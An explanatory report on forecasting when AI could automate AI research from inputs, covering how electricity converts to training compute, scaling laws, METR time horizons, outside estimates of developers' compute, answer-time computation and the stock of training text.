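# Compute, data and energy as proxies for AI research capability, and the limits of input-based timeline models

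## How a forecast gets from inputs to a date

An input-based timeline model forecasts when AI systems will be able to do AI research themselves. The forecaster estimates how fast computing power, data and electricity will grow and how fast methods will improve, decides how much of these inputs a system capable of the research would need, and calculates the year in which growth reaches that amount. The approach uses inputs such as chips and power stations because they can be counted now, whereas a future automated researcher can't be observed. But some steps in the calculation are much less reliable than others, and a reader who sees only the final year can't tell which of them it depends on.

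In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, barring a deliberate slowdown, an AI able to take over all of a leading developer's research would probably arrive during 2027. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

### How a language model is made

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a structure called its architecture. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper on how regulators might use computing power to identify risky models, describes training as the repeated adjustment of those numbers based on data. In the long first stage, called pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. Its average error on text it has not seen before is called the pretraining loss. Predicting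 text well takes a range of skills, since continuing a chemistry textbook or a half-finished computer program requires some knowledge of chemistry or programming.

Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. This works best where a computer can check the answer, for instance by running tests on code. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, credits the method with gains in coding and mathematics. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in the article's example of choosing a new research direction.

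Computation also matters after training. Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before they answer, and the explainer *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* attributes much better results on logical tasks to developers getting models to use extra computation productively in this way. The same model may therefore fail a question with little computation and solve it with more.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train one model, including both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler write that an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, gets through about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that speed, a thousand of them would need roughly a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, the amount above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. Heim and Koessler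 preferred to count pretraining alone, partly because the later stages usually added only about 1% to the total. They wrote before reasoning models came into wide use, so that figure is dated.

A scaling law is a pattern researchers have found across many training runs, in which loss falls along a smooth and fairly predictable curve as training compute increases. Suppose that ten times the compute removes a fifth of the error that training can remove. The next tenfold increase then removes about a fifth of what is left, so each improvement is smaller than the last and takes ten times as much compute. Such a law holds for a given architecture and training method, and it describes only loss. The link between lower loss and greater ability is a separate observation, and Heim and Koessler say only that the two tend to go together.

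### What AI research consists of

AI research is mostly a cycle that starts with an idea, such as reordering the training data to save computation. Researchers write the code, train a handful of small models with the new ordering and a handful without it, and then judge whether the difference is real, whether it would hold in a much larger model, and what to try next. Coding takes labour. Training the small models takes experiment compute, which is the computation a developer uses to try out ideas rather than to do the final training run or serve users. The cycle also requires research taste, which is the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results.

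AI doesn't have to become good at all of this at the same time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest round of tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which included tasks that call for judgement. In one task, models had to design new evaluations, which METR's researchers then assessed. The researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America, although the newest models had moved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". The gap between coding and judgement is therefore real but changing, which makes it awkward to build into a forecast as a fixed handicap.

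AI research also feeds back on itself. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks this loop into stages: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. Each stage can be strong or weak. For example, extra labour achieves little if everyone is waiting for computers to run their experiments on.

### The five links

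A forecast of this kind has five steps. Energy and chips provide compute. Compute, data and algorithms produce a model. The model has abilities that tests can measure. Some level of ability counts as automated research. A growth rate then gives the date when models are expected to reach that level.

Forecasters calculate compute from chips and energy using physics and arithmetic. Total compute is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each can perform per second, the running time and the share of that time spent on useful work. The power each chip draws determines how many chips a given electricity supply can run. Engineers can measure all of these quantities. A forecaster who estimates how many chips companies will buy in 2029, however, is extending an economic trend.

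The step from compute, data and algorithms to a model relies on a fitted trend rather than physics. Scaling laws summarise past training runs, and no accepted theory guarantees that they will hold for a run a hundred times larger. Forecasts account for algorithms through effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the factor by which better methods reduce the compute needed. That factor is also estimated from past results.

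The link from a model to its measured abilities is also a fitted trend, and most such trends use one of two measures. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length means the time a skilled person needs for the task. METR introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and estimates it by fitting a curve of success against human working time and finding where the curve crosses the stated rate. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score that the research group Epoch AI estimates statistically from a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

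Both measures are easy to misread. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a time horizon of eight hours does not mean that the model works alone for eight hours. The tasks are also self-contained, so the model cannot necessarily do whatever an experienced employee does in a working day. The right comparison, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is with a new hire or a freelancer who knows nothing about the project. Epoch AI calculates the index from benchmark results alone, with no assumption about compute or release date. This is useful to forecasters because any relation between the index and compute must then come from the data.

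Deciding which level of ability counts as automated research is a judgement. No AI has yet replaced a developer's whole research staff, so there is no observed case to fit a curve to. Even for the easier milestone of replacing the coding staff, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) says it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to it, or whether any finite one does. METR's tasks offer limited help in choosing a threshold. In a note on the limits of its own measure, METR (2026) pointed out that most months-long human projects require collaboration while its tasks involve none, and that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation. A forecaster still has to choose a threshold, and that choice can be wrong even if every earlier step in the calculation is sound.

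What remains is arithmetic on top of a trend. If the input grows by a constant factor every year, then

years to wait = log(threshold ÷ present level) ÷ log(yearly growth factor).

If the threshold is a thousand times the present level, reaching it takes three years at tenfold annual growth and about five at fourfold. If the forecaster has set the threshold ten times too low, correcting it adds one year in the fast case and about twenty months in the slow one. Faster growth therefore reduces the effect of errors in the threshold, which helps because the threshold has little evidence behind it. But errors in the growth rate shift the date more the further away the threshold is.

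Past growth rates are often more certain than the levels from which forecasters derive them. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time of the horizon changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the variation between individuals would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This supports the trend so far, but whether it continues is again a judgement, because the loop that Davidson describes can speed it up and a shortage of chips or power can slow it down. For example, Lifland and colleagues inferred from a METR report on Anthropic that AI progress was already 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Even their most aggressive modelled forecast, made less than three months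 earlier, had given such an acceleration a chance of under 4%.

### Proxies

A proxy is a quantity people measure in place of the one they want to know. Doctors use body mass index as a proxy for body fat because a scale and a tape measure are cheap. Forecasters use training compute as a proxy for how capable a model will be, and test scores as a proxy for how useful the model would be in research.

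A proxy can change while capability stays the same. A developer can double the compute used in a badly designed training run and get no better a model. Test scores can also rise without an equal gain in capability, because any task that a computer can grade can also be used to train models through reinforcement learning. METR therefore considers it hard to build gradable tests that do not overstate how well models do at real work. Capability can also change while compute barely does. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that changes made after pretraining can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, so two models trained with nearly the same number of operations may differ considerably in what they can do.

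The relation between proxy and target can also change over time. Each year, better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, so a regulator who writes a fixed number of FLOP into law has to revisit it. A forecaster who expresses the threshold in raw training compute has the same problem. Forecasters usually solve this by using effective compute, but they then have to estimate algorithmic progress as well.

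A proxy that ranks models correctly may still distort the size of the gaps between them, which a forecast depends on. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking a person 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while beyond that range difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold steps. The forum post *General capability* raises a similar objection to the ECI by comparing it with IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 can't be assumed to be the same amount of intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. Horizons also vary with the subject of the test. METR found horizons in mathematics fairly similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a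 computer by looking at the screen.

### Why forecasters start from inputs

Forecasters start from inputs mostly for practical reasons, despite the many ways such forecasts can go wrong. Operations, chips and megawatts can be counted, and a FLOP in 2026 is the same as a FLOP in 1990, whereas tests of ability become too easy as models improve. By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its suite had too few tasks hard enough for the best models.

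Inputs also have long records. The database described on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page covers more than 3,700 machine learning models, the earliest from 1950, while METR's time horizons go back only to models from 2019. Epoch AI tracks AI chip sales by quarter.

The main advantage of forecasting from inputs is that companies plan them years ahead. A data centre needs land, a power supply and an order for chips long before anyone trains a model there. Epoch AI can therefore chart the computing capacity of the largest sites through 2028, but nobody can chart benchmark scores that way. Heim and Koessler say one advantage of training compute is that developers can estimate it before training begins. They concede that effective compute and direct tests of ability would be better proxies for risk, but recommend training compute because the others are much harder to obtain.

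Even inputs that can be counted are not always reported. Developers of closed models publish little about their training runs, so outsiders often have to work with estimates for the systems that matter most to a forecast. In the discussion after Epoch AI launched its index, one reply noted that training compute figures were much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones.

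## Energy and training compute

Outsiders often start with a developer's electricity supply when estimating how much computation it does. Converting electricity into arithmetic operations is the most dependable part of an input-based forecast. The result is the number of operations a site could perform, which can be many times the number used to train any one model.

### From electricity to operations

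Some of the power that enters a data centre goes to cooling and electrical losses. Engineers measure this overhead by dividing the site's total power by the power its computing equipment uses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which estimates the chips available to the largest developers, puts the ratio between 1.1 and 1.7. Most of the remaining power feeds the servers, and Epoch AI adds about 14% to the servers' power to cover other computing equipment, such as network switches.

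The number of chips equals the power that reaches the equipment divided by the power per chip. A chip's peak speed depends on how precisely it stores numbers, and is about twice as high in the 8-bit format as in the more precise 16-bit format. Training runs achieve only a share of this peak, called utilisation, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI assumed utilisation of 15% to 35% when it estimated what two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had spent on training.

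The whole calculation is

operations = (site power ÷ overhead ÷ power per chip) × peak speed × utilisation × seconds.

Suppose a one-gigawatt site contains only Nvidia's GB200 chips and spends 100 days training a single model. With an overhead ratio of 1.37, the middle of Epoch AI's range, 730 megawatts reach the computing equipment. Each chip accounts for about 2,090 watts of that, so the site can run about 350,000 chips. A GB200 has a peak speed of about 5 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second, 2.53 times that of the older H100. At 25% utilisation, the site performs about 4.4 × 10^20 operations a second. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, that comes to about 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP, 380 times the threshold for presumed systemic risk under the EU's AI Act.

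Changing one assumption at a time moves the total as follows.

| Factor | Value in the example | Alternative | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site overhead | 1.37 | 1.7 to 1.1 | 3.0 to 4.7 × 10^27 |
| Allowance for other equipment | 14% | 35% to 0% | 3.2 to 4.3 × 10^27 |
| Chip | GB200 | H100 | 2.1 × 10^27 |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit | 1.9 × 10^27 |
| Utilisation | 25% | 15% to 35% | 2.3 to 5.3 × 10^27 |

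The total is also proportional to the length of the run. If every factor in the table takes its worst value, the site performs only 4.4 × 10^26 operations. If every factor takes its best value, it performs 7.5 × 10^27, about 17 times as many. The estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, though, and knowing which chips the site uses rules out much of the range. An error of a factor of two is tolerable in a forecast, because it shifts the date by six months if training compute grows fourfold a year.

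Epoch AI has checked this kind of conversion against a second method. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this to the computing power of 1.74 million H100s, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate estimate, based on OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, gives 1.64 million.

The two methods agree less well for Anthropic. In a memo to investors, OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own, yet Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or it may rent cheaper chips. The capacity estimate could also be wrong, since it came from a competitor.

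### Power as a limit on growth

Forecasters like using power as a proxy because it is hard to hide. A gigawatt site needs permits and a grid contract, and anyone with satellite images can watch the buildings and cooling equipment go up. Chips are also fairly hard to hide. In its September 2026 proposals for monitoring the pace of AI development, Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (reported in Wheatley, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, 2026).

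A site's power supply limits how large a training run it can complete in a given time. The one-gigawatt site in the example would need about seven years for a run of 10^29 operations, so a forecaster can rule out such a run there for now. This limit rises as chips improve. OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025, but according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), its computing power grew about fourfold each year because newer chips do more computation per watt.

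Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. The total computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter doubles every nine months, or grows about 2.5-fold a year.

The leading developers could increase their compute faster than the world's supply of chips grew because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used about 20% to 30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The total is probably still below half when the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta are included. The rest runs recommendation systems, smaller developers' language models, image generators and much else.

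That leaves room to expand, but perhaps only until about 2030. Epoch AI considers two leading developers that start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as the whole industry's. To keep up fourfold growth, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year. Starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, doubling alone would bring annual spending to $8 trillion by 2030. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

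Electricity becomes a constraint at about the same time. If OpenAI kept tripling its power capacity every year from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, it would need about 460 gigawatts by the end of 2030, close to the average electricity consumption of the United States. OpenAI's plans imply a slowdown. It expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, and if that means 12, its annual growth will have fallen from threefold to 2.5-fold.

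Money looks like less of an obstacle in the short run. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic's expansion as a test case and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the first thing to stop compute growth. Two months later, Anthropic's filing to go public listed about $800 billion of chip contracts, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

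A forecaster who extends the recent growth in leading developers' compute past about 2030 is therefore assuming either an economic transformation or a large improvement in chips. Progress could continue without either, because the stock of chips would still grow for years if spending stayed flat, and developers can keep training new models with a fixed amount of compute.

### Who uses the compute, and for what

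The company that owns the largest data centre may not have the best model, or even use the data centre itself. xAI's Colossus 1 was the largest single data centre when it opened in August 2024. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of its successor. The two deals together cost Anthropic up to $15 billion a year.

Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, more than any other company, but about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and products such as recommendation systems use part of the rest. Epoch AI couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, had more compute than OpenAI. In May 2026 it judged that DeepMind looked behind both OpenAI and Anthropic at agentic coding, in which a model carries out programming tasks by itself. Ranking developers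 by the chips their parent companies own would therefore have given the wrong order for agentic coding.

Each developer then divides its compute between research and serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running its models for customers, a split of about 60 to 40. Research took a larger share in the first half of 2026, when, Downing reports, most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers.

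Research compute includes final training runs as well as experiments, and the final runs can be small. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations. The disclosure accompanied his *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, it covers some models that set performance records. The one-gigawatt site in the earlier example could do 10^26 operations in less than three days.

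To estimate the cost of such a run, divide the number of operations by the chip's effective speed (its peak speed times utilisation) to get chip-hours, then multiply by the hourly price. A run of 10^26 operations on H100s, using the 16-bit format at 25% utilisation, takes about 112 million chip-hours. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic paid about $1.95 an hour for the equivalent of one H100 in 2024. At that price, the run costs about $220 million, or 2.5% of Anthropic's bill for the first half of 2026, and ten such runs would account for only a quarter of the bill. Anthropic's larger models may have cost much more, but the figures suggest that much of its research compute goes to something other than the final runs of the models it sells.

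Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research compute during one week in July 2026 and that research carried out by AI used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. That week may not be typical, and neither percentage measures how much compute went to experiments.

Even with full access to the records, an auditor would have trouble separating the compute used to develop models from the compute used to serve customers. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers log every job and report how they divide their compute, including idle compute that is broken, in reserve or not yet in service. They point out that developers may train on customers' conversations with their models, so some of the compute spent on customers also improves the next model. Reinforcement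 learning adds to the difficulty because a model must generate a vast number of attempts at tasks to be scored, and this uses compute in much the same way as answering customers.

Forecasts of AI research need an estimate of how companies divide their compute. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that a leading company in 2027 would use about 35% of its compute for research experiments and another 20% for generating training data. Nobody outside the companies has good enough data to check these figures.

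### How wrong outside estimates can be

Anthropic said that outsiders had typically overestimated the training compute of its models. Co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed this partly to unusually efficient training, although Anthropic can't see its competitors' figures (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Earlier, Willison (March 2025) reproduced a writer's note passing on a correction from Anthropic that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26-FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

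An exchange on the forum LessWrong shows how such estimates go wrong. In a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov revisited an earlier guess that the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations. After the disclosure, Nesov tried a figure a quarter as large and had to change several assumptions to make it fit what was known about Anthropic's profit margins. The developer might have used 16-bit numbers, run the chips at lower utilisation and trained on less text for each parameter. Outsiders cannot observe any of these, and several combinations fit the same prices.

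Nesov also noticed that the word "most" allows exceptions. Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 operations without making the statement false. A reader can therefore learn very little from the disclosure about the largest training run of 2026, which many forecasts try to estimate, although it is quite informative about the typical Claude model.

The effect of such errors depends on how the forecaster sets the threshold. Suppose outsiders overestimate every model's training compute by a factor of three. If the forecaster sets the threshold by extrapolating the relation between those estimates and ability, the threshold is also three times too high, and the errors cancel. If the threshold comes from another source, such as an estimate of the computation in a human brain, present models are further from it than they appear, and at tenfold annual growth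 in effective compute the forecast date is about six months too early.

An overestimate that grows from year to year does more damage. The forecaster will think compute is growing faster than it is and attribute to it gains that came from better algorithms. If the forecaster then models a tighter chip supply while holding algorithmic progress fixed, the forecast would show too sharp a slowdown.

### Models trained with similar compute

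Knowing the exact number of training operations would still leave a lot of uncertainty about what a model can do. Writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind explained why in a 2025 critique of laws that regulate models by training compute.

One reason is that compute used for reinforcement learning can add far more ability than the same amount used for pretraining. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, at its high setting, correctly answered 77% of a set of graduate-level science questions, against 48% for GPT-4o, the model OpenAI probably built it from. The writers guessed that the extra training had used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and they thought the same amount of additional pretraining would have changed almost nothing. However, o1 also does more computation before it answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

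DeepSeek R1-Zero is a cleaner example because its scores come from a single training run. It scored 10% on a mathematics contest at the start of reinforcement learning and 71% after 8,000 steps. That stage used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining. But the model was already strong after pretraining, so these gains don't show that reinforcement learning could replace pretraining.

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher", and the student learns more from each operation than it would from ordinary text. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's measured ability with 3% of the teacher's training compute. A regulator who counts only the student's training compute misses the much larger amount used to train the teacher.

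Training data written by other models also takes compute to produce. Microsoft's phi-4 was trained partly on text generated by GPT-4o, and generating that text took about a quarter of phi-4's pretraining compute budget. The EU's AI Act counts this compute, but President Biden's executive order on AI, since withdrawn, did not. Neither counts the compute that developers use for reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

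Lawmakers could respond to steadily improving pretraining by periodically lowering the threshold. The writers argue that this isn't enough when the training process keeps changing, because nobody yet understands how much each kind of compute contributes or how the kinds interact. They still consider compute thresholds useful for deciding which models deserve closer examination, partly because auditors can check the figure after training. Anthropic seems to take a similar view. According to IT之家, it now recommends a threshold of 10^25 operations rather than 10^26 because the higher figure could miss some very capable models, and it expects the change to affect its own models more than most competitors'.

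Forecasters have a harder task than regulators, who can set a low compute threshold and test any model that crosses it. Forecasters have to predict how much ability a given amount of compute will produce several years from now, with training methods that don't exist yet.

### Computation at answering time

A trained model's results also depend on how much computation it does on each task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured this by increasing AI agents' budgets of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. An agent can use a larger budget to keep working on one attempt, checking and correcting it, or to make several attempts.

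AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports steady improvement on most of the tests as models were given more tokens. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. About 8% of AISI's own hacking tasks were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. No model completed a longer simulated attack, which would take a human expert around 20 hours, until its budget reached 30 million tokens. Extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program. On a test of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

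AISI estimated the best models' time horizon on hacking tasks, meaning the length of task at which they succeed 80% of the time. With the same models and training compute, the estimate rose from about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours at 50 million.

Newer models also gained more from a large token budget than older ones did, so the budget affects the measured rate of progress as well as the measured level of capability. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A forecaster who fits a growth rate to tests with small budgets may therefore predict too late a date for automated research. But a developer pays for every token, and a model that needs an enormous budget to do a researcher's job may not be worth running at scale.

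Chip supply still matters to the forecast because a developer with an excellent model but few chips could be unable to run it for long enough, or in enough copies, to do much research. Epoch AI estimates that global capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw arithmetic capacity of the world's chips grew only 2.6-fold. In May 2026, it found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

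### Why compute still matters

According to IT之家, McCandlish argued that the amount of compute reveals less about the pace of progress than outsiders expect, but stressed that compute remains an important foundation of AI research. These claims are compatible because a developer that needs little compute for its final training runs may need a great deal to discover the methods that make those runs efficient. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that growth in research compute accounts for a large part of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's work, a speed-up that METR had attributed mostly to help from AI.

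Anthropic's spending supports McCandlish's view. The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and Epoch AI finds that this spending is growing about fourfold a year. Some of the compute serves customers, but most goes to research. That would be hard to explain if efficient training had made compute unimportant, since Anthropic considers itself unusually efficient.

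More efficient methods don't remove the need for large training runs. Nesov suggested that Fable 5.0 might have taken 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and that methods discovered since then might reduce the requirement by a factor of three. Matching it would still take 10^26 operations, which is beyond most organisations. These figures are guesses, but the same reasoning applies to any saving that isn't enormous. A developer with a hundred times as much compute as its rival can also use the more efficient method to train a larger model.

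Training compute is more useful for comparing two models when the gap between them is large. Heim and Koessler estimate that changes after pretraining can be worth a five- to twentyfold increase in compute, which suggests that smaller gaps are weak evidence of which model is better. Gaps of a hundredfold or more are much harder to make up. For predicting when AI will automate AI research, a developer's total research compute is a better input than the size of one training run, because it also includes experiments and the compute used to run AI researchers. However, outsiders have to estimate this total from power, spending and occasional disclosures.

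## Data

Training a model requires data as well as chips. Forecasters tend to call all training material "data", although developers obtain different kinds in different ways and count them in different units.

### Four kinds of data

Developers pretrain models mainly on text written by people, which they gather from web pages, books and published code and count in tokens. They often include synthetic data, which is text written by models, in the same total. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Korean developer SKT, gives a single figure of 8.2 trillion tokens for a mixture of web text, code, books and synthetic data.

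Expert demonstrations are step-by-step records of a task done well, which the model learns to imitate. Developers can count them in examples or in hours of expert work. Reinforcement learning uses automatically graded tasks. Each task has a prompt and a grader, such as a set of tests that a program must pass, and the model works on it inside an environment, such as a code repository or a replica of a website. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for an Epoch AI newsletter in January 2026 and put the usual price of a task at $200 to $2,000. A replica of a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost $300,000.

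Tokens are a poor common unit even for text. Their length depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces. The language model Motif 3 was trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, but *Motif 3* (2026) reports that the same text would be more than 15 trillion tokens with any of the other tokenizers its developers compared. Token totals can also count the same text more than once. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 23.8 trillion training tokens, drawn from 13.7 trillion unique tokens.

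Token counts are a poor measure of reinforcement learning data. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, by Mechanize, a company that sells such tasks, assumes 64 attempts at each task and 500,000 tokens per attempt, so a prompt of a few lines leads to 32 million tokens of output in one training run. How much the model learns from those tokens depends on the task's difficulty, because if all the attempts succeed or all fail, there is nothing to compare. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one interviewee would drop a task once the model passed it about 70% of the time. The same tasks may therefore be much less useful for training next year's model.

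### How much text a model needs

Researchers often write the scaling law for pretraining as

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are constants fitted to past runs. E is the error that no amount of training removes. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third as the text grows. A developer who increases only one of them gets less and less for it, because the other term stays where it was.

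Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training compute C is roughly 6 × N × D. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that a given amount of compute goes furthest at about 20 tokens per parameter, at least in models that use all their parameters on every token. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, use this ratio to calculate the text a run needs:

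D = √(20 × C ÷ 6).

Training with a hundred times the compute takes ten times as much text. Developers often train a smaller model on more text than this because smaller models are cheaper to run. At 200 tokens per parameter, the same compute uses about three times as much text.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Text at 20 tokens per parameter | Text at 200 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 18 trillion tokens | 58 trillion |
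| 3.8 × 10^27 (one-gigawatt site, 100 days) | 113 trillion | 356 trillion |
| 5 × 10^28 | 408 trillion | 1,290 trillion |

Developers who run short of text can train on it for more than one pass, or epoch. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports worthwhile gains up to about 16 epochs, after which returns fall very quickly. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measures the value of repeated text by how much fresh text would have produced the same loss. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five epochs in runs with up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs in runs with 300.

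Repeating training data too many times makes a model worse. Of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could compare with a single pass over the same text, about a quarter ended with a higher loss. For a fixed pool of half a billion tokens, they predict that loss is lowest at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs, and that any further compute raises it. These models are thousands of times smaller than the leading ones, so the exact numbers may not carry over. Beam's developers stayed well within the safe range, averaging 1.73 epochs overall and 2.32 for code.

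### The stock of human text

In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues predicted that developers would use the entire stock of high-quality text by 2024. In 2024, they moved the date to 2028 for two reasons. Carefully filtered web pages had proved better training material than collections of books and scientific papers, and were far more abundant. Other researchers had also shown that models could learn from the same text several times.

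The revised estimate starts from the web pages that search engines index, which contain about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range of 130 to 2,100 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues judged that 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text was good enough for training, and allowed for several epochs. This gave an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. The largest training datasets at the time held around 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. The researchers forecast an 80% chance that a single training run would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032.

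At that growth rate, the largest datasets would contain about 58 trillion tokens in 2026. Beam used less than half of that, 23.8 trillion including repeats, and Motif 3 and A.X K2 used even less. These are not the leading models, whose developers seldom publish such figures. But Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. At the usual ratio of tokens to parameters, that limits their training text to 18 trillion tokens. The limit rises to about 180 trillion at 2,000 tokens per parameter, the most extreme ratio that Villalobos and colleagues considered. Most of these models probably used far less than the full stock of text, although Anthropic's largest may have come closer.

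Shortages can still hurt long before then. The research organisation Forethought thinks limits on the quantity and quality of data already reduce the gains from larger pretraining runs (*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, 2026). Beam's training mixture suggests this is because particular kinds of text are scarce. Its developers made more than two passes through their code data in training but left more than a quarter of their multilingual web text unused.

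If the supply of text stopped growing, developers could keep enlarging their models. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could deliver as much progress as another hundredfold increase in compute would under normal scaling. Progress from pretraining would then level off.

Synthetic data could add far more text. OpenAI's models were reportedly writing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. However, models trained repeatedly on model-written text can produce more uniform and less realistic output. Mixing in human text reduces the problem, and synthetic data works best where a computer can check the answers. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) measures data by the amount of unique human text that would give the same performance in one epoch. This is a better unit than the raw token count, and it puts human, repeated and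 synthetic text on one scale. But a developer has to train the models before calculating it, so it is of little use as an input to a forecast.

### Data for research skill

Mathematics and coding were the first subjects of large-scale reinforcement learning because their answers are easy to check. Forethought notes that data on coding is abundant while data that demonstrates good research taste is scarce. A good researcher may drop nine ideas out of ten without writing down why, and the published paper describes only the tenth. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the governance institute GovAI, argues in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that much of the necessary data doesn't exist, because it is in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has run.

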